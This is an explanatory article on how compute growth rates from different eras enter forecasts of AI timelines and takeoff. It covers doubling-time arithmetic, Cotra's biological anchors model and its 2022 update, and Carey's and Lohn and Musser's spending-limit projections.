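# How compute growth trends from different eras entered forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

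## How a growth rate for compute becomes a forecast date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. AlexNet, the image classifier that made neural networks popular in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as much. Its training run is the largest known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

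More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and compute is easier to count than ideas or data. Many forecasters therefore guess how much compute it would take to train an advanced AI, measure how fast training compute is growing, and work out when it will reach that amount.

The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate, which has varied by era. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. It also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in 2015–16, whose compute doubled about every 10 months. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) had put the doubling time since 2012 at 3.4 months.

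### The basic formula

Forecasters usually measure compute growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and training compute grew by nine OOMs from AlexNet to Grok 4. A doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double.

The most speculative input is the training requirement, the amount of compute needed to train the AI in question. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used a median of 10³⁶ FLOP for AI that could perform nearly all cognitive tasks. Such an estimate has to specify which year's algorithms it assumes, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability. Davidson assumed 2020 algorithms and counted later improvements as extra "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. If algorithms have become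 ten times as efficient since then, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷.

The waiting time is then a distance divided by a speed:

**years to wait = (log₁₀ of the requirement − log₁₀ of today's compute) ÷ (OOMs per year from compute + OOMs per year from algorithms)**

A forecast has to measure today's compute in the same units as the requirement. The raw gap between Grok 4 and Davidson's median is 36 − 26.7 = 9.3 OOMs. But if algorithms improved by 0.45 OOMs a year for five years after 2020, that progress has already covered about 2.3 of those OOMs, leaving a gap of about 7.

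Closing a gap of 10 OOMs takes about 33 doublings of compute, assuming for now that algorithms don't improve. Those doublings take 9 years at 3.4 months each, 17 years at 6 months, 28 years at 10 months, and 55 years at 20 months. Two forecasters who agree on what advanced AI requires could therefore give dates 46 years apart, each using a published growth rate.

Algorithmic progress narrows that spread. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or 0.45 OOMs a year. Adding this rate to compute growth in the denominator cuts the 17-year wait to 9.5 years and the 55-year wait to 16. The wait under the older growth rate is then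 less than twice the wait under the newer one, down from more than three times.

One reason not to rely too heavily on this is that the algorithmic rate is much less certain than the compute rate. Ho and colleagues measured it only for pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, and left out later refinements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute doubles every 6 months, the wait for 10 OOMs is 11 years at the low end of that range and a little over 4 at the high end.

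The two terms in the denominator may also not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates for 2017–2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, slower compute growth would also slow the measured progress in algorithms. As a crude illustration, if 88% of the algorithmic term shrinks in proportion when compute growth drops from the 6-month rate to the 20-month rate, the 16-year wait becomes 28 years. The size of the effect is uncertain because the result rests on small experiments extrapolated across about five OOMs, but a forecaster who slows compute and leaves algorithms untouched is assuming that algorithmic progress doesn't depend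 on compute growth.

### Converting between units

The literature expresses the same growth in at least four ways: as a doubling time, an annual multiple, orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, or an instantaneous rate. If compute doubles every T months, it multiplies by 2^(12/T) each year. The base-10 logarithm of that multiple is the number of OOMs per year. Its natural logarithm is the instantaneous rate, which economists prefer. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the instantaneous rate gives the doubling time in years.

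| Doubling time | Yearly multiple | OOMs per year | Instantaneous rate per year | Years to cross 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | 2.45 | 9.4 |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | 1.61 | 14.3 |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | 1.39 | 16.6 |
| 10 months | 2.3× | 0.36 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| 20 months | 1.5× | 0.18 | 0.42 | 55.4 |

The instantaneous rate causes the most confusion. A quantity growing at a rate of 1.39, or "139% a year", quadruples each year, which in everyday terms is a 300% increase.

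Rates also combine differently depending on the unit. OOMs per year and instantaneous rates are added, while yearly multiples are multiplied. For doubling times, the reciprocals are added, so if compute doubles every 6 months and algorithmic efficiency every 8, effective compute doubles every 1 ÷ (1/6 + 1/8) = 3.4 months. OpenAI coincidentally gave the same figure for compute alone, so it is worth checking whether a quoted doubling time describes compute or effective compute.

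### How researchers fit the trend

Each data point estimates the compute used in one model's final training run. It excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments because developers rarely report them. Researchers count the operations directly when a paper describes the model fully. Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation rate. OpenAI's analysts used both methods for AlexNet. Their estimate based on two graphics chips running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed was almost the same as the direct count. Such estimates can be off by a factor of two or three, which is less than half an order of magnitude.

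Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 notable systems going back to 1952, plotted the logarithm of training compute against publication date, and fitted straight lines. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a plot, and the slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. To gauge the uncertainty, they refitted the lines on 1,000 random resamples of the data, with each compute estimate multiplied by a random factor between a half and two.

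The central estimates of the doubling time were 21.3 months for 1952–2010 (95% interval 17 to 29 months), 5.7 months for ordinary models from 2010 to 2022 (4.3 to 9 months), and 9.9 months for the very large models (7.7 to 17 months). For the very large models, the uncertainty in the doubling time alone means that closing a 10-OOM gap could take anywhere from 21 to 47 years.

That last group is also the least reliable. It has only 16 models, which the researchers first chose by eye and then justified with a statistical threshold. They said they were not confident in the division and that the apparent slowdown could be noise. This is a problem for forecasters because the largest runs are the most likely to reach a training requirement first.

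The choice of dates and models explains most of the disagreement between OpenAI's estimate and that of Sevilla and colleagues. OpenAI's fit used about 15 systems and ended with DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own, larger dataset to the same period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Extending the period to early 2022 gave 5.7 months. An unusually large model near the end of a sample steepens the fitted trend, but the same model flattens it once a few more years of data place it nearer the beginning. Moving the start of the deep-learning era from 2010 to 2012 barely changed the result.

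Later data show the same sensitivity. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, a 2024 update with three times as many compute estimates, found growth of 4.1× a year for notable models since 2010 and 5.3× for models that ranked among the ten largest at release. Growth in the top-ten group slowed after 2018 to 4.2× a year, or to 3.3× if the sample includes two AlphaGo systems. Training compute for language models grew 9.5× a year from mid-2017, but it started low and was catching up with the rest of the field.

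Epoch AI also estimated the compute growth rates a forecaster would have found in June 2020 using only the data available then. These were 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the largest. Closing a 10-OOM gap would take 20 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* in November 2026, is 5× a year for leading language models since 2020.

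### Extending the line or adding up its causes

A forecaster can simply extend the fitted line. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that if growth of 5× a year continued until 2030, training runs could use roughly 3,000 times more compute. Extrapolation needs few assumptions and has a decent record over a few years. However, it doesn't explain why compute grows, so it gives no indication of when the growth should stop.

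A forecaster can instead build the rate from its parts. The compute in a training run equals the dollars spent on it multiplied by price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar of hardware buys, so the growth rates of spending and price-performance add when measured in OOMs per year. The biological anchors model, Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast, works this way. The forecaster has to predict willingness to spend, the most a developer would pay for the compute of one run. Forecasters often also set a spending cap, beyond which compute grows more slowly.

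According to Epoch AI's current figures, chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023 (0.17 OOMs), and training costs are rising 3.5× a year (0.54 OOMs). Together these make 0.71 OOMs a year, almost exactly the observed growth in training compute, although the three figures cover different periods. Roughly three quarters of the growth therefore comes from increased spending. Without it, compute would double about every 21 months, which is the rate from before 2010. So the slow historical trend is also a fair guess at how fast compute will grow once budgets stop growing.

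Epoch AI's breakdown of the physical causes of compute growth in large models since 2018 is consistent with this. Faster chips contributed 1.41× a year, more chips 1.69×, and longer training runs 1.53×. Buying more chips and running them for longer both cost money, and training runs cannot keep getting longer without delaying the finished model.

Spending can't grow much faster than the economy indefinitely. OpenAI estimated in a 2018 post that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. If the hardware for one run cost $5 million and price-performance doubled every 20 months, continuing the 3.4-month doubling trend would have required $1 trillion of hardware for a single run within about six years. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend but expected that it could continue for several more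 years.

A developer can also put off the limit temporarily by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5× a year. If the world's stock of computing power also grows 2.5× a year while the largest run grows 5×, that run's share of the stock doubles annually. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% in under seven years.

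The year in which growth must slow depends on revenue, investors and the supply of chips, and forecasters have made very different guesses about it. Many models include a reversion date, when fast growth gives way to the older trend, and apply the basic formula separately to the orders of magnitude of compute growth before and after that date.

### When AI arrives and how fast it takes off

A timeline forecast is about when AI will reach a given level of capability, and a takeoff forecast is about how quickly it will go from one level to another. Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them.

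The length of takeoff is also calculated by dividing a distance by a growth rate, but the distance is different. Davidson's best guess is that training AI for the full set of tasks takes 4 OOMs more effective compute than training AI for the first 20%, though anything from 1 to 8 seemed plausible. If effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, takeoff lasts 8 years. This simple calculation leaves out the help that AI itself would give to research. The full model includes it and has a median of about 3 years.

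With a constant growth rate, the arrival date of AI and the length of takeoff can change independently. In the simple version, raising both thresholds by 2 OOMs would delay AI by 4 years without changing the length of takeoff. In practice, the growth rate is unlikely to be constant. If advanced AI needs relatively little compute, developers will reach the 20% mark while the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, and they can achieve much of the remaining increase in compute by buying more chips. If it needs a great deal of compute, they may run out of chips to buy before takeoff begins.

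According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a faster takeoff counterintuitively implies a later arrival for a fixed training requirement, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up the research.

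## Growth built from spending and hardware prices in the biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released the biological anchors model in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The model estimates the year in which a developer could first afford the compute to train such an AI as a single large model. If compute is the main constraint on AI, this estimate also forecasts when transformative AI will arrive.

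### The six anchors

Nobody can measure the training requirement of a model that doesn't exist yet, so Cotra estimated it in six ways, using the human brain as a reference point. The lifetime anchor sets the requirement equal to the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Three neural network anchors start from the brain's processing power and estimate how much training a network of that power would need. They differ in how much experience the network needs to tell whether a change has improved its performance, from seconds to years. The genome anchor assumes the same processing power but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. According to Epoch AI, the median requirements range from about 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor to 10⁴¹ for the evolution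 anchor. Cotra also assigned a 10% probability to all six being far too low.

### The inputs for spending, prices and algorithms

These requirements were far out of reach when Cotra wrote. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days to months would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, much more than the world's total wealth. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly budgets grow and how quickly the cost falls.

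Cotra projected both from 2025 to 2100, with all amounts in 2020 dollars:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that cost from 2025 | about 2 years |
| Spending cap | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| GDP growth of that economy | 3% a year |
| Compute per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years |
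| Most compute a dollar can ever buy | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Halving time of the training requirement | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor |

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts about hardware in AI forecasting, explains that spending, prices and algorithms each follow a logistic curve in the biological anchors model, which means steady exponential growth that then flattens towards a ceiling. The effect of these inputs is easier to see if we first assume that exponential growth continues all the way to each ceiling and then stops.

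### The growth rate these inputs imply

If spending doubles every 2 years and prices halve every 2.5, raw compute doubles every 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2.5) = 1.11 years, or about 13 months. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as GDP, which doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year. Falling prices then account for nearly all the growth in raw compute, which doubles about every 27 months.

The model's growth before 2025 was much faster. Cotra noted that reaching a $1 billion run by 2025 would require spending to double about every 6 months. If prices were already halving every 2.5 years, compute would double about every 5 months.

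| Period | Spending doubles every | Raw compute doubles every | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 6 months | 5 months | 0.72 |
| 2025 until the cap | 2 years | 13 months | 0.27 |
| After the cap | 23 years | 27 months | 0.13 |

So the model assumes deep-learning-era growth for only five years. In 2025 the rate drops to 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, closer to the pre-2010 rate of 0.18 than to the rate of 0.60 since then. After the cap, compute grows more slowly than it did before deep learning.

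The date of the cap follows from the table of inputs. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so at 3% growth, 1% of it comes to $243 billion in 2025. Spending starts at $1 billion and has to catch up with a cap that is itself growing. After t years the two are equal when

**2^(t/2) = 243 × 1.03^t**

which gives t = 17.3. The largest run therefore reaches the cap in 2042, at a cost of about $400 billion.

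The same inputs imply a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, close to what Grok 4 actually used. That figure rises to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2042 and 2 × 10³² FLOP in 2050.

Spending growth had to slow at some point in a forecast that ran to 2100. If spending had kept doubling every 6 months after 2025, it would have reached 1% of GDP in 2029. The timing and sharpness of the slowdown are debatable.

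### How Cotra set the slowdown

Cotra based the $1 billion starting point on the pace of spending at the time. She guessed that the most expensive unreleased run so far had cost $2–8 million, and predicted that the largest run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021. She also thought that several companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that earned little. If spending had quadrupled every year from $80 million, the largest run would have passed $1 billion in late 2023, so the 2025 date allowed for slower growth.

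Cotra expected companies to need a stronger incentive to spend more than $1 billion, and assumed that the prospect of training a transformative model would be enough. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the model's inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, quotes Cotra's reasoning about how much a company could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. Such companies had market values around ten times their cash. Cotra thought one of them might borrow 10–50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100–500 billion. On that basis, a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project by about 2040.

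Some of that money would go to salaries, data and smaller experiments. Cotra estimated that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run.

After 2025, spending grows at the rate needed to go from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. This rate, expressed as a doubling time, reflects Cotra's judgement about how much money large technology companies could raise. She didn't fit it to any historical trend in compute.

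### Why sources give both 2 and 2.5 years

The model's public input sheet has a spending doubling time of 2 years, while Hadshar's comparison and Davidson's takeoff report both use 2.5. Part of the difference comes from rounding. Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles 6.6 times, or once every 2.26 years, which Cotra called "about two years". An exact 2-year doubling time would give $181 billion in 2040 instead of the intended $100 billion.

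The rest of the difference probably comes from the logistic curve. The input sheet defines its figure as the doubling time in 2025, the start of the period, and growth slows from there. Hadshar derives a doubling time of 2 years for 2025–2040 and says doubling times then lengthen as spending approaches the cap. Cotra reviewed that comparison and agreed that 2.5 years was a sensible figure for 2025 onwards.

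A rough calculation supports this reading. Suppose spending, as a share of the cap, follows a standard logistic curve with an initial doubling time of 2 years. The largest run then costs about $120 billion in 2040, close to Cotra's target, and the average doubling time from 2025 to 2045 is 2.4 years. Spending reaches half the cap in 2042 and 90% of it in 2049. The two figures can therefore describe the same curve, one at its start and the other on average.

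The choice of spending doubling time matters more when rebuilding the model with a constant growth rate. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, raw compute doubles every 15 months instead of every 13 until spending reaches its cap, which happens in 2047 instead of 2042.

### The 1% cap

Cotra assumed that a single training run could cost at most about 1% of GDP, based on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, an average of 0.3% a year. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6% spread over its four peak years, an average of 0.9% a year.

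These precedents are budgets for whole projects, but the cap covers only the compute for the final run. Cotra's ratio of total project cost to final run cost is 2 to 10, so a run costing 1% of a year's GDP implies a project costing 2–10%. The low end of that range falls between the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo, so the cap is less cautious than it first appears.

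Ryan Carey's 2018 analysis of OpenAI's compute trend, which *Transformative AI and Compute* describes, also capped spending at 1% of US GDP, the scale of a megaproject, and concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* later adopted Cotra's cap as a threshold, which it put at $233 billion. If training costs grow from a $3.27 million run at their historical rate of about 0.49 OOMs a year, the largest run passes this threshold in 2032. Cotra's projection starts from a much more expensive run but reaches the cap a decade later because its spending grows much more slowly after 2025.

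### Objections to the cap

One commenter on the draft questioned the use of national GDP because the most likely developers are multinational companies, whose fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. The commenter thought basing the cap on the world economy would raise it about fourfold, even allowing for some fragmentation.

Cotra had considered using world GDP, but then wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination is likely to be weaker across the whole world than at the scale of a nation. National GDP also offered more precedents for comparison. Cotra remained unsure about the choice and suggested a more detailed alternative, which was to estimate how much economic value a transformative model would create and how much of it the developer would capture, then work out what a rational company should invest.

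The commenter replied that the spending might not be rational in this sense, because a philanthropist or a company's exploratory budget could fund a run that an ordinary investment case would not justify. Cotra agreed that this was possible but thought companies were more likely to spend less than the rational amount, because a transformative model could bring unprecedented profits and companies might not be able to raise enough capital.

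This dispute has a limited effect on the forecast. Making the spending cap four times as high changes nothing before 2042, and spending reaches the higher cap around 2047. From then on, the largest training run has four times as much compute, an increase that would otherwise take about 4.5 years at the post-cap growth rate. Forecast dates in the 2050s could therefore come about 4.5 years sooner, while earlier dates would move less or not at all.

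Another commenter objected that a government could get more compute for the same money by forcing chip prices down to cost. Nvidia charged about $33,000 for its H100 chip, and the commenter guessed that it could break even at $1,500. At that price, a government spending 1% of GDP would get 22 times as much compute, equivalent to about nine years of spending growth at Cotra's rate. The $1,500 figure is shaky because it comes from comparing the H100 with a gaming product whose chip is a similar size, and ignores the H100's more expensive memory and packaging. But the objection holds in a weaker form, since the model can't represent a buyer powerful enough to change the price.

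The cap is also based on the assumption that GDP grows 3% a year until an AI arrives that would transform the economy. Karnofsky considered it possible that weaker systems would earn a lot of money or make compute cheaper, which would fund larger models sooner than projected. Some of the tournament forecasters in Hadshar's comparison went further, arguing that AI's effect on the economy would raise the spending cap arbitrarily high. Cotra partly accepted this criticism in her 2022 update, and Davidson built a model around it.

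Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, asked whether the spending path was too generous and whether anyone would pay $100 billion to train one AI in 2040. Alexander noted that the United States spent about 0.5% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project at its height, equivalent to around $100 billion in 2022. By 2040, in a richer economy, Google or a few individual billionaires might be able to afford that much, though it would take most of their fortunes.

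Government restrictions, rather than money, might also limit compute growth. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update argued that governments could slow AI by restricting chip production, since chip factories are expensive, few in number and hard to hide. Cotra's report explicitly left out events that would halt the normal progress of AI research, so its forecast is conditional on governments allowing the spending. The commenter worried that this condition could matter more than anything in the model.

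### Prices and algorithms

Falling hardware prices account for nine tenths of the growth in raw compute after spending reaches its cap. This is a problem because Cotra considered the price forecast the part of the model most likely to be "knowably mistaken" and trusted it only until about 2040.

Hardware price-performance had doubled roughly every 3.5 years in the decade to 2018, more slowly than before. Cotra gave this slower trend some weight as a sign of diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology, and Nvidia's newest chip, the A100, seemed to return to doublings every 2 to 2.5 years. Cotra settled on a doubling time of 2.5 years.

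Cotra also listed specific improvements that could make compute about 144 times cheaper over 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Spreading research costs over longer product cycles, lower sale prices as progress slows, and economies of scale would each contribute a factor of 2. A 144-fold gain in 20 years is one doubling every 2.8 years, so the chosen rate is slightly more optimistic than this list supports. Cotra expected prices to level off after about six orders of magnitude of improvement, which at the assumed rate wouldn't happen until the late 2070s.

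The model treats algorithmic progress as a steady fall in the compute needed to train transformative AI. The main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance at image classification had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model that nobody has built. This adds 0.09–0.15 OOMs of effective compute a year. Cotra spent less time on this input than on any other major one. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the model's error to it.

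The model also limits how far algorithmic progress can reduce each anchor's compute requirement. It allows the smallest reductions for the anchors that need the least compute, because Cotra reasoned that they leave less room for improvement. For the short- and medium-horizon neural network anchors, the algorithmic gains stop in 2040, two years before spending reaches its cap.

### The forecast of about 2050

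Combining the supply side with the anchors gives a rough year when each median requirement becomes affordable. Epoch AI reports the medians and weights below. The dates come from a simplified calculation with hard limits and a 2-year doubling time for spending, so Cotra's smoother curves would put most of them somewhat later.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Requirement halves every | Maximum reduction | Affordable in about |
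|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² FLOP | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2038 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ FLOP | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ FLOP | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2055 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2078 |

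The anchors' compute requirements span 13 orders of magnitude, but their forecast dates span only 50 years, partly because Cotra allowed more algorithmic progress for the anchors that need the most compute.

Each anchor is a wide probability distribution around its median. Cotra combined them and put the probability that the compute would be affordable at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability passed 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

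Cotra expected the model to be too aggressive about the near future, when other bottlenecks such as regulation could delay AI even if the compute were affordable. It was probably too conservative about dates more than roughly 50 years away, since by then researchers might have found routes to transformative AI that don't depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra published an update that moved the median from about 2050 to about 2040. Most of the shift came from a lower training requirement. Cotra now thought that AI able to automate most machine learning research would be enough, because it would quickly lead to AI that could do everything else. Such an AI would be smaller and could learn from shorter tasks. The update lists its reasons roughly in order of importance, with these considerations first.

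The 2020 report extended the trends in hardware and algorithms without accounting for what drove them. Cotra later wanted to link progress to research investment. If AI products became profitable before transformative AI arrived, investment would rise above its historical trend, and hardware prices and training requirements would fall faster than the original model assumed. Early AI systems could also do some of the research.

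Cotra wasn't more optimistic about the spending path itself, and thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was slightly less likely than before because a market downturn had hit technology companies hard. But Cotra saw about a 15% chance that training transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion, which would make the cap irrelevant.

The update also corrected the starting level of compute per dollar. Cotra had based the 2020 figure on an ageing chip, the V100, whose replacement offered 2 to 3 times as much compute per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the public rental price, and they were using about half of their chips' theoretical speed, up from a third. Together these made compute nearly ten times cheaper than the report had assumed. The update kept the halving time at 2.5 years. At the 2020 model's growth rates, raw compute would take about three and a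 half years to grow by this much before the cap and seven years after it.

The new forecast put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The probability rises by a little over 3 percentage points a year from 2030 to 2036, almost 4 from 2036 to 2040, and 1 in the 2040s. One commenter found the drop surprisingly steep. The forecast implies that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving by 2050.

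Cotra replied that the shape reflected a temporary boom in spending. Training budgets were still small in 2022, so companies could increase them quickly, and each large increase gave them another chance of reaching the requirement. If the boom hadn't produced transformative AI by the 2040s or 2050s, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep multiplying that amount. Compute would then grow more slowly, and the yearly probability would rise more slowly too.

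With the 2020 inputs, algorithmic gains and spending growth both reach hard limits between 2040 and 2042 for the short- and medium-horizon anchors, and growth in effective compute falls by about two thirds. This slowdown is roughly the right size to explain the sharp drop in probability. The commenter accepted that growth would eventually slow, but argued that such a sharp drop would require high confidence that the slowdown would come right around 2040. Spreading the slowdown over a range of possible dates would make the probability decline more gradually and leave more of it in the 2040s.

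## Projections in which fast growth reverts to Moore's law

A simpler method than the biological anchors model's is to extrapolate the measured growth rate and estimate how long it can last. Compute grows at the deep-learning rate until developers can no longer afford to sustain it, then at about the pre-2010 rate, but it is difficult to decide when that change will happen. Sevilla and colleagues noted that the older rate roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

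### Carey's calculation

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how soon OpenAI's trend would exhaust any plausible budget. The answer depended on what the largest experiment cost at the time, how fast that cost was rising, and the most anyone could pay.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, then the largest experiment, cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold about every year. The price of a unit of compute had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but only every 12 years recently. From these rates, Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

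Carey capped spending on a single government experiment at 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion. A company could spend perhaps $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. $200 billion is 4.3 orders of magnitude more than $10 million, so the government would reach its limit in 5 to 6 years, in 2023 or 2024. Companies would reach theirs in about 3.7 to 4.6 years. If specialised chips made compute another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last 3 to 4 years longer. Carey's overall range of 3.5 to 10 years puts the end of the trend between 2022 and 2028.

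In the footnotes, Carey calculated that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this brings the government's limit forward by only four to six months, because the cost is growing so quickly.

These dates are upper bounds, since developers could lose interest before they run out of money. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that the trend would continue for another five years on proven hardware technology, but by Carey's figures, companies would have dropped out by then.

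Compute can grow a great deal even if a fast trend lasts only a few years. Carey estimated that simulating a human brain for 18 years, at the level of individual neurons, would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the trend would pass this amount within 3.5 years. If that much compute were enough for human-level AI, the trend would reach it before hitting the budget limit.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. Both are reasons to expect slower progress. Researchers in other fields usually interpret rapidly rising inputs this way. In drug development, for example, spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed flat, and the industry treats this as a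 problem. Garfinkel accepted that the optimistic interpretation could be right if some known amount of compute were nearly sufficient for advanced AI and developers could reach it before growth slowed. But he thought it very difficult to make a convincing case for every step of that argument.

### Lohn and Musser's calculation

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the exercise at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Their paper, *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022), kept OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time but started from the price of renting Google's AI chips. Running at full speed, the chips provided one petaFLOPS-day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, for about $450. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would take just over a million petaFLOPS-days to train and cost more than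 $450 million.

With prices held constant, they compared the projected cost of a single training run with some famously expensive projects:

| Benchmark | Cost | Date the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
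| US GDP | more than $20 trillion | June 2026 |

Falling prices would only slightly delay the date when the largest run costs as much as US GDP. That date would move from June to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest.

Lohn and Musser's end date looks later than Carey's because they use all of US GDP as the ceiling. Starting from $450 million in late 2021 and doubling every 3.4 months, the cost of the largest run would reach Carey's $200 billion in mid-2024, which is when the government would run out of money under Carey's slower estimate. The two calculations agree because they extend the same trend.

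The supply of chips gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each lasted three years. If the trend continued, by December 2025 training one model would require every data-centre chip in the world for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they estimated, the date would be only a year later.

Errors in costs or ceilings therefore matter little at this growth rate. Tripling the cost of compute brings every date forward by about five months. An error in the growth rate matters much more, and there was already evidence of one. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, while the trend implied 20,000. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov had earlier found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Lohn and Musser saw that recent models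 were falling behind the trend and suggested that the slowdown might have begun. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* also reported that the largest models' compute appeared to be growing more slowly in the early 2020s than in the 2010s.

If we instead start from GPT-3's cost of about $1.65 million at the same rental prices and double it every 6 months, the largest run costs as much as US GDP in 2032. Lennart Heim, one of the researchers who measured the 6-month trend, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could theoretically cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). He also noted that a developer would need quite impressive capabilities to justify spending even 1% of GDP.

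### Epoch AI's three scenarios

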